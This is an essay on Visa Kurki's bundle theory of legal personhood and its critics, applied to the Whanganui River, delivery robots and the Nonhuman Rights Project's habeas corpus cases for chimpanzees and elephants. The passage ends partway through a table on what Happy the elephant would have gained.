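# Visa Kurki's bundle theory of legal personhood, the Nonhuman Rights Project and AI

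## The usual definition of a legal person and Kurki's case against it

Legal personhood is the status the law gives to human beings and corporations. A legal person can typically own property, be a party to contracts and go to court, though an infant needs someone else to make the decisions. Lawyers contrast persons with things, which persons own. The status has not always covered every human being. American law before the Civil War classed slaves as property, and the common-law doctrine of coverture merged much of a married woman's legal existence into her husband's. Legal theorists mostly neglected the notion for decades, but they have returned to it because campaigners now seek legal personhood for animals, New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River in 2017, and some writers think AI systems may be next.

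According to the usual definition, whoever holds a legal right is a legal person. Suppose an animal welfare statute forbids an owner to beat a pet dog. The duty exists at least partly for the dog's sake, so it seems fair to say that the dog has a legal right, and the definition then makes it a legal person. Almost no lawyer would accept this conclusion, because the owner can still sell the dog and nobody can normally sue in the dog's name if the owner breaks the statute. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject either the definition or the claim that the dog has a legal right.

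Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, thinks the usual definition, which he calls the Orthodox View, is wrong. In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), and more briefly in *Legal Personhood* (2023), he argues for replacing it with the Bundle Theory, on which legal personhood is a cluster of many separable rights, protections, powers and liabilities. His case against the Orthodox View depends heavily on how one defines a right.

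### What it is to hold a right

The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld noticed in 1913 that lawyers use the word "right" for several different things. Kurki illustrates the point with a woman called Jane, who can see her neighbour's garden from her house. She has a right to look, in the sense that nothing forbids it. But the neighbour owes her nothing, and may put up a tall fence. Hohfeld called this kind of permission a privilege, and most writers now call it a liberty. A claim-right always comes with a duty that someone else owes to the holder. If Maria has borrowed money from Ali, Maria has a duty to pay and Ali has a claim-right to the payment. Some theorists would keep the word "right" for claim-rights alone.

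This does not yet explain what makes Maria's duty one that she owes *to Ali*, rather than one that only concerns Ali.

On the will theory, the answer is control. Ali can demand the money or let Maria off, and having that enforceable choice over her duty is what it means to hold the right. On the interest theory, the answer is benefit. Maria's duty serves Ali's interests, because receiving money is typically good for the person who receives it. ("Typically" matters here: Ali does not lose the right if this particular payment happens to do Ali no good.)

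Both theories give the same result for the debt, but not for the dog. The dog can neither demand that its owner obey the welfare statute nor waive the owner's duty, so many will theorists would say it holds no rights. On the interest theory, the dog has a right because a sentient animal has an interest in not suffering pain, and the statute serves that interest. The same reasoning applies to a newborn baby, who has many interests but no control over anyone's duties.

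### The Orthodox View and its attractions

The Orthodox View is a family of definitions. Kurki sets out four:

- On the Rights-or-Duties View, a legal person is whatever holds legal rights or bears legal duties. A single right will do.
- On the Rights-and-Duties View, a legal person must have both.
- On the Capacity-for-Rights View, a legal person is whatever has the capacity to hold rights or bear duties, whether or not it has any at the moment.
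- On the Legal-Persons-as-Rights-and-Duties View, the legal person is the set of rights and duties itself, and not the creature or organisation that holds them.

The Rights-and-Duties View awkwardly implies that infants are not legal persons, because they bear no legal responsibilities. A New York court nevertheless relied on this version in 2014, when it refused to extend legal rights to a chimpanzee.

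The Capacity-for-Rights View dominates in civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe. Folková (2024), in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, reads Czech private law as a good example of the Orthodox View in general. Article 15 of the Civil Code defines legal personhood as the capacity to have rights and obligations, and Article 17 reserves rights and obligations to persons. "Capacity" here means a status that a legal system confers, not a natural ability. An adult slave could understand a bargain as well as anyone but lacked the legal capacity to make an enforceable contract.

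The view of the person as a set of rights and duties belongs above all to the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. For Kelsen, "human being" is a concept of biology and "person" a concept of jurisprudence, and it is a mistake to look for the legal person among creatures of flesh and blood. (Folková also lists a fifth version from the 2019 book, which ties personhood to the capacity to take part in legal relations, and thinks the Czech Code leans towards that one. Kurki considers it untenable.)

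Defining legal persons in one of these ways has several advantages, and Kurki acknowledges much of this himself. The definition is easy to state and fairly precise, so one can in principle work out whether any given entity is a legal person. It also suits the vocabulary of civil-law countries, where the ordinary synonyms for "legal person" (*Rechtssubjekt*, *sujet de droit*, *sujeto de derecho*) can all mean "subject of rights". And the notion of a capacity for rights is useful in private law, which is largely a framework in which people and companies acquire rights and duties by dealing with one another or injuring one another.

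The view also has tradition behind it, though less than its defenders tend to think. Lawyers often trace the division of the world into persons and things to the Roman jurist Gaius, who divided his textbook into persons, things and actions. Kurki thinks this is probably a misreading, because Gaius discussed slaves under both persons and things, which would be strange if the two categories excluded each other. On Kurki's account, modern scholars developed the strict division, from the sixteenth-century humanist Hugues Doneau to Friedrich Carl von Savigny in nineteenth-century Germany, and the English philosopher John Austin brought it to the English-speaking world after studying in Bonn.

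### The discrepancy problem

Kurki tests a definition against the beliefs jurists already share about which entities the term "legal person" covers. He calls these extensional beliefs. Jurists hold that born, living, sentient human beings and corporations are legal persons, that animals and foetuses are not, and that slaves were not. A good definition should fit most of these beliefs or give us a strong reason to change them.

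His main objection is that the Orthodox View cannot do so once we combine it with either of the leading theories of rights. The table shows the mismatch.

| Entity | Usually classed as a legal person? | Holds rights on the interest theory? | Holds rights on the will theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult of sound mind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foetus | No | Yes, for instance against some forms of abortion | No |
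| Dog | No | Yes | No |
| Slave in the antebellum United States | No | Yes | Yes, for instance to appeal a criminal conviction |

The Orthodox View requires the column of usual classifications to match one of the two columns on rights, but it matches neither. The will theory excludes dogs from legal personhood, but it also excludes infants. Kurki made this point with foetuses and newborns in an earlier chapter, *Why Things Can Hold Rights* (2017). Slaves are a problem for the Orthodox View under either theory, because American law protected them in some of the ways it protects animals and also let them appeal convictions.

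Switching to another version of the Orthodox View doesn't help much. The Capacity-for-Rights View still counts the dog as a legal person if it holds a right, since anything that holds a right must be capable of holding one. Requiring both rights and duties correctly excludes the dog, because dogs bear no duties. But it wrongly excludes the infant, and it wrongly counts the slave as a legal person, since courts could convict slaves of crimes.

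So three claims conflict: the Orthodox View, the modern theories of rights, and the shared belief that animals are not legal persons and slaves were not. Kurki gives up the Orthodox View, but one could give up another claim instead. Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021), in *Animals, slaves, and beyond*, attack both of the others. They argue that the shared beliefs about who is a legal person are less value-neutral than Kurki thinks, and that a grossly immoral belief, such as the belief that slaves were not persons, should not serve as a fixed point for analysis. They add that the conflict appears only if one accepts contestable values and contestable readings of the law.

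I think the complaint about slavery does limited damage, whatever its moral force, because the dog and the infant together still produce the conflict without the example of slaves. The complaint about contestable readings is more serious. Whether the dog holds a right depends on whether a duty that benefits the dog is thereby owed to it, and many lawyers would deny that it is. Raffael Fasel, another of Kurki's critics, notes that continental European lawyers do not commonly think of animals as already holding rights. A lawyer can avoid the conflict by rejecting the interest theory for animals and finding some other way to credit infants with rights, but Kurki has shown that this requires a theory of rights other than the two standard ones.

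### Partial persons, and Solveig

Even with such a theory, Kurki argues, the Orthodox View is too blunt for much of legal history. Slaves were nonpersons for most purposes but persons for the purpose of criminal liability. Under coverture, a husband took outright possession of his wife's moveable goods and managed her land, but needed her consent to dispose of it. Women then gained legal powers in stages. If one right is enough to make someone a legal person, these women were legal persons all along, and the definition doesn't capture what changed.

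A defender of the usual definition could reply that nothing is missing. Married women were persons who had few rights and later gained many, and we can describe the change by listing the rights. That position seems coherent to me, but it means we learn very little about someone's situation from the fact that they are a legal person, and it becomes hard to see why people have fought over legal personhood.

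Kurki's last objection is specifically to the Capacity-for-Rights View. If a legislature makes it a crime to batter or kill some creature, then on the interest theory the creature has rights against battery and killing. The legislature does not first have to declare that the creature "can hold rights within criminal law". Such a declaration would not change the creature's legal position, although giving the creature standing in court or the status of a crime victim would.

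Kurki also imagines a woman, Solveig, who can own property and enter contracts, but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequences. She has the capacity for rights that private lawyers care about. Kurki finds it "at least somewhat strange" to call her a legal person, and concludes that legal personhood must consist partly in actually having certain protections, not only in being able to acquire rights. The example is less decisive than it looks, because a corporation also owns property and enters contracts, has no body to protect, and is a textbook legal person. Solveig's position is so strange because, unlike a corporation, she can be killed. Still, the example shows that when we call a *human being* a legal person, we normally mean more than that she can own property and enter contracts.

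### Fasel's reply

The most direct challenge to all this comes from *Shaving Ockham* (2021), Fasel's review of Kurki's 2019 book. Fasel argues that Kurki has refuted a position that his main targets in the animal rights debate do not hold. Those targets are Steven Wise, the lawyer who led the Nonhuman Rights Project's court petitions for captive animals, and the legal scholar Gary Francione. Kurki reads both as equating legal personhood with holding legal rights.

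Wise's writings are not consistent on this. He argued that Hohfeld's legal relations can exist only between persons, and Kurki inferred that, for Wise, animals hold no rights at all. But as Fasel points out, Wise wrote in 1998 that criminal statutes in some jurisdictions had already created claim-rights for animals. Wise wanted "dignity rights" for animals, meaning fundamental rights such as those to bodily liberty and bodily integrity. Francione likewise accepted in 1995 that a simple application of Hohfeld would give animals "all sorts of rights". He thought these were too weak to be called rights, and contrasted them with rights that stop others from sacrificing the holder's interests for their own benefit.

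Fasel's Fundamental Rights View builds on this and defines a legal person as a holder of *fundamental* legal rights. These rights are complex sets of protections for a being's basic interests. Competing interests cannot easily override them, and the holder or a representative can enforce them in court. Fasel then applies the definition to Kurki's own test cases. Human beings have fundamental rights, while animals and foetuses generally do not and slaves did not. Children and adults may hold different ones. Corporations have some in many jurisdictions, such as the right to property. Fasel asks why we need a bundle theory if this short definition gets every case right.

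Fasel seems to me mostly right about how to read Wise and Francione, and the two sides never disagreed by much. Fasel quotes Kurki's admission that a thicker notion of rights "does indeed correspond to the extensional beliefs much better". But the discrepancy problem is still an objection to anyone who does equate personhood with having rights of any kind, or with the capacity for them, and the Czech Civil Code shows that Kurki did not invent that position.

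The proposed definition is harder to judge. In 2023, Kurki treats it as a new formulation of the Orthodox View, meant to answer some of the criticisms while keeping the old simplicity. That description is a little ungenerous, since the change from *any* right to *fundamental* rights removed the problem with the dog. It is also unclear how much simplicity is left, because Fasel's fundamental right combines strong protection of basic interests with access to the courts, and both are on Kurki's own list of what makes up legal personhood.

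The Fundamental Rights View looks weakest when applied to corporations. Kurki remarks, in another context and as a broad generalisation, that European corporations are typically not subjects of fundamental rights law. Fasel would dispute this for the right to property. But if a country stripped its companies of every fundamental right and left the rest of company law alone, the companies would still own buildings, sign contracts and sue their debtors. I doubt any commercial lawyer would say they were no longer legal persons.

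Kurki proposes using two terms. Anything that holds a legal right or bears a legal duty is a *legal subject*, and the simple definition is correct for that term. "Legal person" is reserved for the richer status. The dog under the welfare statute is therefore a legal subject but not a legal person. Kurki calls this distinction "at least a partial compromise", and it does resolve the puzzle about the dog.

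Fasel had already objected to the distinction as it appeared in the 2019 book, because civil lawyers treat "legal subject" and "legal person" as the same thing and would have to give up a long-standing habit of speech. Fasel prefers to say that there are several kinds of legal personhood, which overlap without sharing any one feature, and that private law and public law may each have their own. Solveig would then be a person in private law but not in public law. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2020, when deciding whether a citizens' initiative on fundamental rights for nonhuman primates was lawful. It held that the Swiss Civil Code's definition of who holds rights and duties does not govern every area of Swiss law.

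## Kurki's alternative: legal personhood as a bundle

Under Kurki's Bundle Theory, whether something is a legal person depends on which of nine *incidents* of legal personhood it has. Seven are passive, meaning that an entity can have them without being able to act. The other two are active and require the ability to act and some understanding of legal matters such as contracts.

The table applies the list to two of Kurki's examples: Mari, a newborn baby, and Solveig, this time an ordinary adult with the law's full protection. The third column applies it to a dairy cow in a typical Western country.

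| Incident | Mari | Solveig | Dairy cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Passive* | | | |
| Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | Yes | Yes | No, only welfare rules |
| Capacity to benefit from special rights, such as rights under a contract | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capacity to own property | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not being ownable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standing in court | Yes, through a representative | Yes | Normally no |
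| Victim status in criminal law | Yes | Yes | Normally no |
| Capacity to suffer legal harm | Yes | Yes | No, the owner suffers it |
| *Active* | | | |
| Legal competences, such as the power to make a contract | No | Yes | No |
| Legal responsibility | No | Yes | No |

The first four incidents determine what others owe Mari. Special rights are rights against particular people, such as a seller who has promised her something in a contract that an adult made in her name. The next three matter once somebody has broken a duty. If a careless driver injures Mari, the law can recognise the injury as a harm to *her*, so the driver owes her compensation and a representative can sue in her name. If the driver hits the cow instead, the owner has lost property, and the owner sues. Welfare legislation may well give the cow a few rights on the interest theory, but her owner can still sell her or send her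 to slaughter.

Solveig manages her own affairs and answers for what she does. Childhood lies between Mari's position and hers, and Kurki uses Finland's statute on religious freedom to show how a child gains the active incidents gradually. Until a child is 12, the people with custody decide whether she belongs to a religious community. From 12, they can change her membership only with her written consent. From 15, she can join or leave on her own initiative if they agree, and as an adult she decides alone. Asking only whether she holds a right would miss these changes, because the answer is the same at every age.

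### A cluster, like ownership

Kurki describes legal personhood as a cluster property. An entity qualifies by meeting enough of a weighted list of criteria, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own.

Kurki models legal personhood on ownership, which many property theorists also analyse as a bundle. An owner can normally possess a thing, use it, lend it and sell it. But a landlord who lets a flat for ten years still owns it, even though the tenant has possession.

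Legal personhood works similarly. Mari is a legal person with neither of the active incidents. A company is also a legal person, although it has no body to protect and its founder can sell it. An entity can also have an incident or two and still fall well short of legal personhood. Some American states let people leave money in trust for a pet, and Kurki thinks one could argue that such a pet already owns property. That would be a weighty incident, because ownership tends to bring others with it. For example, someone may need to go to court on the pet's behalf, and a trustee who squanders the money may have to pay it back. Even so, the pet lacks most of the incidents, and someone still owns it.

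Kurki treats being a legal *thing* the same way, as a matter of degree. A legal thing is, roughly, something that people can own. Person and thing are separate measures, so an entity can score low on both. Medieval England and Sweden banished outlaws and stripped them of their rights, but nobody could own an outlaw, so outlaws were neither persons nor things. An American slave on trial for a crime was, to a limited extent, both a person and a thing. Ending an animal's status as property would therefore not by itself make it a legal person, and a legislature could give an animal some of the incidents of legal personhood while it still had an owner.

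### Legal subjects and legal platforms

Kurki calls anything with a legal right or duty a legal subject, and something can be a subject of one branch of law but not of another. Mari is a passive subject of contract law because she can be a party to a contract and to a lawsuit about it. Solveig is an active subject because she also decides which contracts to make. The cow is not a subject of contract law.

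Kurki reads Finnish criminal law as more inclusive, because it protects the interests of human beings, foetuses, animals and organisations such as companies in a way that gives them all rights on the interest theory. Having protected interests is still different from having the procedural status of a victim, which comes with rights and powers in the criminal case. Kurki suggests that we can see legal personhood as having the right kind of subject status across many branches of law. This is rather close to Fasel's proposal that private law and public law may each have their own kind of person.

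Kurki also needs to distinguish a person from a *legal platform*, which is a set of rights and duties. Suppose Mary, a vet, sets up a one-person company called Mary Inc. She can now sign contracts either as Mary or as Mary Inc., but she is still one person, with two legal platforms. Each platform has a name, and its parts are connected, so a bad loan that bankrupts Mary Inc. affects all of its creditors. The two platforms are also separate, at least in one direction, since Mary Inc.'s creditors normally cannot take Mary's house. Mary can sell Mary Inc., but she usually cannot get rid of the platform she has had since birth.

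Lawyers use "legal person" for both the platform and whoever holds the rights in it, which Kurki thinks causes a good deal of confusion. Kelsen's "person", for example, is what Kurki calls a platform.

The distinction also helps with an old puzzle about infants. Suppose Mari, an infant, inherits a house and the property tax falls due. Many civil lawyers would say that the duty to pay is Mari's, though nobody expects a baby to pay. On Kurki's analysis, the duty is part of Mari's platform, her guardian bears it while the guardianship lasts, and Mari is supposed to benefit.

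### The Anything-Goes View

Kurki calls the popular view that virtually anything could be a legal person the Anything-Goes View. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales stated it clearly in 2021. Asked whether AI systems can be legal persons, they answered "unequivocally 'yes'", because of how law works and regardless of what the AI is like. They argued that a head of state, a legislature or a court only has to decide that the system has the status.

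The Finnish legal scholar Raimo Siltala reached a similar position by thinking about religion. Idols and holy books cannot speak, so priests and prophets speak for them. Siltala saw "no inherent objection" to appointing a legal spokesman for a river, a rock or a sacred forest in the same way. The Polish legal philosopher Paweł Banaś put the challenge to Kurki in the title of a 2021 critique, *Why Cannot Anything Be a Legal Person?*

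In *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, Kurki (2022) finds two main arguments for the view. The first is that legal authorities decide what legal terms apply to, and scholars should defer to them. The second is that if the law can make a person out of a corporation, which is invisible and intangible, it can do the same for a river.

Kurki argues against deference on the ground that making law and explaining it are different jobs. Theorists have long argued over whether ownership is a bundle of rights or a form of dominion over an object, and a legislature could not settle that debate by passing a statute. He also imagines a corrupt elite that sets up a legal person called the Great Spaghetti Monster, declares it a god with a claim to public money, and appoints itself as the god's representative. A judge who applies this law may have to reason as if the monster existed, but someone who wants to know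 who actually holds the rights has no reason to do so.

Kurki thinks the argument from corporations fails because it confuses platforms with persons. If "corporation" means the platform, the example shows only that sets of rights and duties can be legal persons in Kelsen's sense, and a river is not such a set. If it means the organised group of people who run the business, the example shows that human groups can be legal persons. Such groups have purposes and act on them, so they resemble individual humans in ways that rivers do not.

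This seems right about corporations. The reply to deference is less complete, because it shows only that a declaration does not settle the matter, and Kurki still has to explain what does.

### Kurki's limits

On Kurki's account, the passive incidents of legal personhood consist mostly of claim-rights, and the active ones of duties and competences. He therefore argues that a legal person must be able to hold claim-rights, or to bear duties and exercise competences.

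Kurki's argument about claim-rights starts from the idea that breaching a duty owed to someone wrongs them. Only a being with a stake in how things go can be wronged, and only sentient beings, meaning those with experiences and a point of view, have such a stake. Kurki borrows here from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Rain is good for a plant, somewhat as petrol is good for a car, because it keeps the plant working, but the plant has no point of view from which anything could be good or bad. Broader accounts, on which any self-maintaining system has interests, risk giving interests to flames and hurricanes.

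Kurki makes an exception for groups that act together or combine their members' interests, because these groups consist of sentient beings. The main candidates for legal personhood are therefore sentient beings and group agents, with AI systems as a possible third.

Not much of this comes from the Bundle Theory itself. Folková observes that the list of incidents is analytical, whereas the limit on who can have them rests on a moral judgment about which beings have ultimate value, or value for their own sake. One could accept all nine incidents and reject the limit. Kurki acknowledges the moral element. He notes that Joseph Raz, whose account of ultimate value he uses, denied that animals have such value, while Matthew Kramer, another interest theorist, thinks animals can hold rights.

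The sentience requirement also raises a problem about permanently comatose people and infants born without most of their brain, who are not sentient but whom lawyers broadly regard as legal persons. Kurki calls these cases "exceedingly difficult" and allows that one possible conclusion is that such people cannot hold rights. The Anything-Goes View avoids this problem because it does not require sentience.

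### The sip of coffee, the river and the robots

Kurki tests the Anything-Goes View by asking whether a legislature could make a legal person of a sip of coffee he took at 5.35 p.m. on 26 June 2022. He finds it hard to understand what such a law would mean. The example counts against the view if "anything" is meant literally. Siltala's method might still work, since a legislature could set up a fund in the sip's name and appoint a guardian to run it. Kurki would presumably answer that this creates a platform, and that a guardian who stole the money would not have wronged the sip.

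Kurki says much the same about the Whanganui River. A 2017 New Zealand Act describes Te Awa Tupua, which comprises the river from the mountains to the sea, as "an indivisible and living whole" and declares it a legal person with a legal person's rights, powers, duties and liabilities. If the river floods, Kurki argues, it makes sense for the administrators to pay compensation out of Te Awa Tupua's funds, even though it makes no sense to ask whether the river intended the damage or could have foreseen it. Likewise, if someone agrees to clear plastic from the water for a fee, the administrators must ensure that the fee is paid.

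So Kurki regards Te Awa Tupua as a platform. He argues that its administrators owe their duties to sentient beings, as a group, who depend on the river. On this reading, the arrangement resembles one in the Australian state of Victoria, which created a legal person, the Victorian Environmental Water Holder, to look after water for its rivers without declaring the rivers themselves persons. Kurki accepts that the New Zealand Act is valid law. He also thinks a legal fiction can be justified as a mark of respect for the Māori, who regard the river as a spiritual entity.

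Folková objects that Kurki treats the river primarily as a body of water, while the Act, following Māori thought, includes its "physical and metaphysical elements" and does not separate the sentient parts from the rest. Kurki partly concedes this in 2023, accepting that someone who agrees with the Act's claims about what the river is can sensibly regard it as a legal person. The remaining disagreement is about what exists, which a theory of legal personhood can't resolve. But the choice of reading could matter in practice. If a dam would harm the river but benefit most of the creatures that depend on it, guardians with duties to the river would have a reason to oppose the dam that guardians with duties to those creatures may lack.

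A Virginia statute, as Kurki quotes it, gives small delivery robots on pavements and crossings "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian under the same circumstance". Gunkel takes this at face value and concludes that the legislature has given robots rights and responsibilities.

Kurki doubts it, and follows Kelsen's suggestion about how to read such provisions. A German commercial statute provided that goods not returned in time count as approved by the buyer. The legislature wanted the same consequences to follow as if the buyer had really approved them, and this wording saved it from writing out the rules again. Virginia's legislature may likewise have used "pedestrian" as shorthand for a set of traffic rules. The same part of the Virginia code also refers to the rights and duties of bicycles, and few people would conclude that a bicycle holds rights.

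Kurki leaves open whether the robots have rights, because that depends on the theory of rights. But he denies that they are legal persons, because they lack virtually all of the incidents. A driver who crushes one, for example, presumably owes compensation to its owner and nothing to the robot. On the usual definition, a single right would make a delivery robot a legal person, so we would have to settle the theory of rights before we could classify it.

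The statute is a weaker objection to the Anything-Goes View, however. Virginia's legislature did not declare the robots to be persons, at least in the words Kurki quotes, and someone can think it *could* have done so without thinking that it did.

### The missing boundary

The robot is an easy case because it has almost none of the incidents on the list. Harder cases expose the most obvious weakness of a cluster, its lack of a clear boundary. Kurki admits that his theory is considerably more complex than the usual definition, which draws a clearer line. He accepts that there is no sharp break between mere right-holders and legal persons. Folková notes that he never states a minimum number of incidents. Kurki says instead that the incidents depend on one another and function together in society.

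Hermansson (2023) goes further, arguing in *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood* that legal personhood is not a cluster at all. Hermansson agrees with Kurki that holding rights and being a legal person are different things, and adds as evidence that Swedish companies can hold some rights before registration and after dissolution, when they are not legal persons. But if personhood were a cluster, no incident would be necessary, and Hermansson thinks at least three are, because every legal person in existing law seems to have some form of standing, the capacity to benefit from special rights and the capacity to own property. Kurki offers no example of a legal person entirely without standing, and it is hard to see the point of creating one whose rights nobody could enforce.

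Hermansson's alternative keeps the cluster but gives it a fixed core. The core contains what an entity needs to take part in property law, broadly understood: holding and transferring property, making agreements, being liable for breaking them, and going to court over these matters, through a representative if necessary. Protection of life, victim status and criminal responsibility are typical additions.

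This looks like an improvement as a description of present-day law, particularly for companies, but it ties personhood closely to property. Kurki mentions that medieval monks were not allowed to own anything, and it would be odd to conclude that they were not legal persons. Kurki also considers a future legal status for animals that would include strong protection and some form of standing, but no property. Hermansson replies that a theory should not obscure how the law works now for the sake of possible cases. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe existing law, but less so if we want to use the concept to discuss changing it.

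Hermansson also objects that a cluster concept is useless for legal reasoning. If no incident is necessary, a lawyer who learns that something is a legal person cannot infer that it can own property or that it has any other particular incident. According to Hermansson, Mocanu (2022) raises a similar objection in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, which uses the Bundle Theory to examine a proposal for partial legal capacity for AI.

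Kurki largely accepts the point about inference, but he thinks lawyers rarely need to reason from "legal person" in the abstract. They reason from narrower categories, such as "natural person" (a human being) or "limited liability company", each of which has a known set of incidents. We usually infer whether something is a legal person from its legal situation.

Vague boundaries are also more common in law than the objection suggests. Hermansson's own example is the Swedish concept of an employee, which no statute defines. Courts weigh several factors, none of them necessary or sufficient. They still manage to apply the concept, but they have case law to guide them, and there is hardly any case law on where legal personhood begins for a chimpanzee or a robot.

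## The Nonhuman Rights Project's habeas corpus cases through Kurki's theory

Most American case law on whether an animal can be a legal person comes from petitions by the Nonhuman Rights Project, which asks courts for habeas corpus on behalf of captive chimpanzees and elephants. In a habeas case, a court orders whoever holds a captive to justify the detention, and frees the captive if the justification fails.

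Two of the Nonhuman Rights Project's early clients were chimpanzees in New York State. Tommy lived in a small cage on a used-trailer lot, and Kiko in a cage in a cement storefront. Eugene Fahey, a retired judge who took part in one of their appeals, describes the petitions in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026). The organisation argued that keeping the chimpanzees captive at all was unlawful and wanted them moved to a sanctuary. It did not accuse the owners of cruelty or ask for better conditions.

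### Wise's argument

Steven Wise, who founded the Nonhuman Rights Project, sets out its reasoning in *The Struggle for the Legal Rights of Nonhuman Animals Begins* (2019). Habeas corpus comes from the common law, which judges develop case by case. Wise takes the values that a state's judges profess, mainly liberty and equality, and asks whether those judges can consistently reserve these values for human beings.

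New York's highest court held in 1986 that patients must have the final say over their medical treatment, because the legal system cherishes individual autonomy. Scientists' affidavits in the Nonhuman Rights Project's cases describe chimpanzees and elephants as autonomous too, meaning that they direct their behaviour by thinking rather than merely reacting. Wise argues that if the law protects liberty for the sake of autonomy, an autonomous chimpanzee has a claim to the same protection. On this argument, autonomy is sufficient for the right to liberty but not necessary, so infants and people in comas would keep the right.

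The argument from equality is that a chimpanzee resembles a human being in the respect that matters for captivity, and that the captor's only reason for treating it differently is its species. Wise compares this reason to race and gender, which people once used to deny others their rights.

Wise thinks a chimpanzee can be a legal "person". He follows the jurist John Salmond, who defined a person as any being the law regards as capable of rights or duties. In *Byrn* (1972), a case about foetuses, New York's highest court held that legal personality is a matter of policy, not biology. A court can therefore recognise a chimpanzee as a person for one right without changing anything else. Wise even accepts that an animal could win a habeas case and still be somebody's property.

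This is a modest request, and it relies on principles that the judges have endorsed. The argument's weakest step is probably the one from human autonomy to animal autonomy. The patients in the 1986 case were already rights-holders, and autonomy explained why they should get to make a particular decision. It does not follow that autonomy made them rights-holders. Guiding one's behaviour by thought is also much less demanding than understanding and refusing a medical treatment.

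### The New York rulings

An intermediate appeals court rejected Tommy's petition in *Lavery* (2014) because chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties". The court relied on the idea of a social contract, in which society grants rights in return for responsibilities. It recognized that infants cannot bear duties either, a problem Kurki also raises, and replied that human beings *collectively* can bear legal responsibility. But that reply makes an infant a person because of its species, regardless of its own abilities.

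The court also cited *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defined a person as an entity with rights *and* duties, citing Salmond. As Wise points out, Salmond had written rights *or* duties. The error in effect replaced one of Kurki's versions of the Orthodox View with another. The organisation obtained a promise that the definition would be corrected, but it came too late to help Tommy.

Wise also answered the demand for duties by arguing that Tommy was seeking what Hohfeld called an *immunity* rather than a claim-right. A person has an immunity when others lack the legal power to change their legal position. Freedom from enslavement is an immunity, because nobody has the legal power to make you a slave. But keeping a chimpanzee in a cage is a physical act, not an exercise of legal power, and a rule against it would place a duty on the keeper. The right that matches this duty is an ordinary claim-right.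 Wise's case doesn't need the distinction, though, since infants hold claim-rights without bearing duties.

A different department of the same appeals court heard a second round of petitions in 2017. It accepted that infants and comatose people have rights without duties, but answered that they are "still human beings, members of the human community".

In May 2018, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal. Fahey, then one of its judges, agreed with the refusal but wrote separately that both lower courts had reasoned wrongly. He argued that the capacity for duties cannot be the test, because a parent can seek habeas corpus for a small child, and that a court assumes its conclusion if it simply points out that a chimpanzee is not human. Fahey thought it arguable that a chimpanzee is not a person, but wrote that "there is no doubt that it is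 not merely a thing". Kurki's theory is compatible with this remark, because it treats personhood and thinghood as separate matters of degree.

The same court did hear the case of Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years, and ruled against her by five votes to two on 14 June 2022. In the majority opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), DiFiore gives several reasons. Habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human, so Happy's intelligence is irrelevant. Animals cannot bear duties, "neither individually nor collectively". The organisation asked only for Happy's transfer from one confinement to another, not for her release, which the judges took as an admission that she had no right to be at liberty. Finally, a ruling for Happy would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", since it would threaten farming,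 medical research and pet ownership and bring many petitions with no clear standard for deciding which species qualify.

The point about transfer is weaker than it sounds, because a wrongly detained infant has a right to be freed even though the court must also put the infant in somebody's care.

Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented. Rivera called Happy's captivity "an affront to a civilized society", as E&E News reported. Wilson proposed that courts weigh the value to the captor and society of confining an animal against the value of releasing it. The majority objected that habeas corpus is about whether a detention is legal, not about where a judge thinks the captive would be better off. This is a serious problem for Wilson's test, because a judge applying it would have had to decide whether moving Happy would put her health at risk, as the zoo's chief veterinarian had testified,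 and how much that risk mattered.

### Rulings since Happy's case

No appeals court in the United States has granted such a petition. The Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 in 2025 against five African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. Justice Maria Berkenkotter wrote that the question "boils down to whether an elephant is a person" (quoted in the ABA Journal), and that the elephants had no standing to seek habeas corpus because an elephant is not a person.

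Michigan's Court of Appeals ruled against seven chimpanzees in October 2025. It classed them as property and said an exception for intelligent animals would have "no natural stopping point", according to Mondaq's *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another Personhood Case*. It also relied on the social contract, reasoning that a chimpanzee cannot give up part of its natural liberty in exchange for the protection of law. The Michigan Supreme Court declined to review the case in July 2026. In her dissent in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), Justice Elizabeth Welch made the familiar objection that, by this reasoning, people too young or too ill to make such an exchange would also lose habeas corpus.

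In January 2026, a Pennsylvania judge set a hearing on five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo. The Nonhuman Rights Project celebrated this as the state's first habeas order for an animal, but the judge dismissed the case the next month. The appeals court affirmed the dismissal on 5 October 2026. Kunselman wrote in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (2026), "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." Chattels are movable property, and the Great Writ is habeas corpus.

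An appeals court in Hawaii had reached the same result in January 2026 for two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. Hiraoka's opinion in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu* (2026) holds that the state's habeas statute covers only "persons", that the plain meaning of the word excludes animals, and that the older common-law writ was no broader. The Hawaii Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard argument on 9 November 2026. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project asked only for a ruling that the elephants are eligible for a hearing. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

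Courts abroad have sometimes gone further. In 2016, an Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee at the Mendoza Zoo. The judge declared her a "non-human legal person" and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary.

### What Happy would have gained

Kurki's list of incidents can be used to measure how much the organisation was asking for. The table applies the list to Happy, assuming the court had ordered her transfer and done nothing else. This application is not Kurki's own.

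| Incident | Would the order have given it to Happy? |
|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | Partly: some liberty, but no right to life |
| Capacity to benefit from special rights | No |
| Capacity to own property | No |
| Not being ownable | No |
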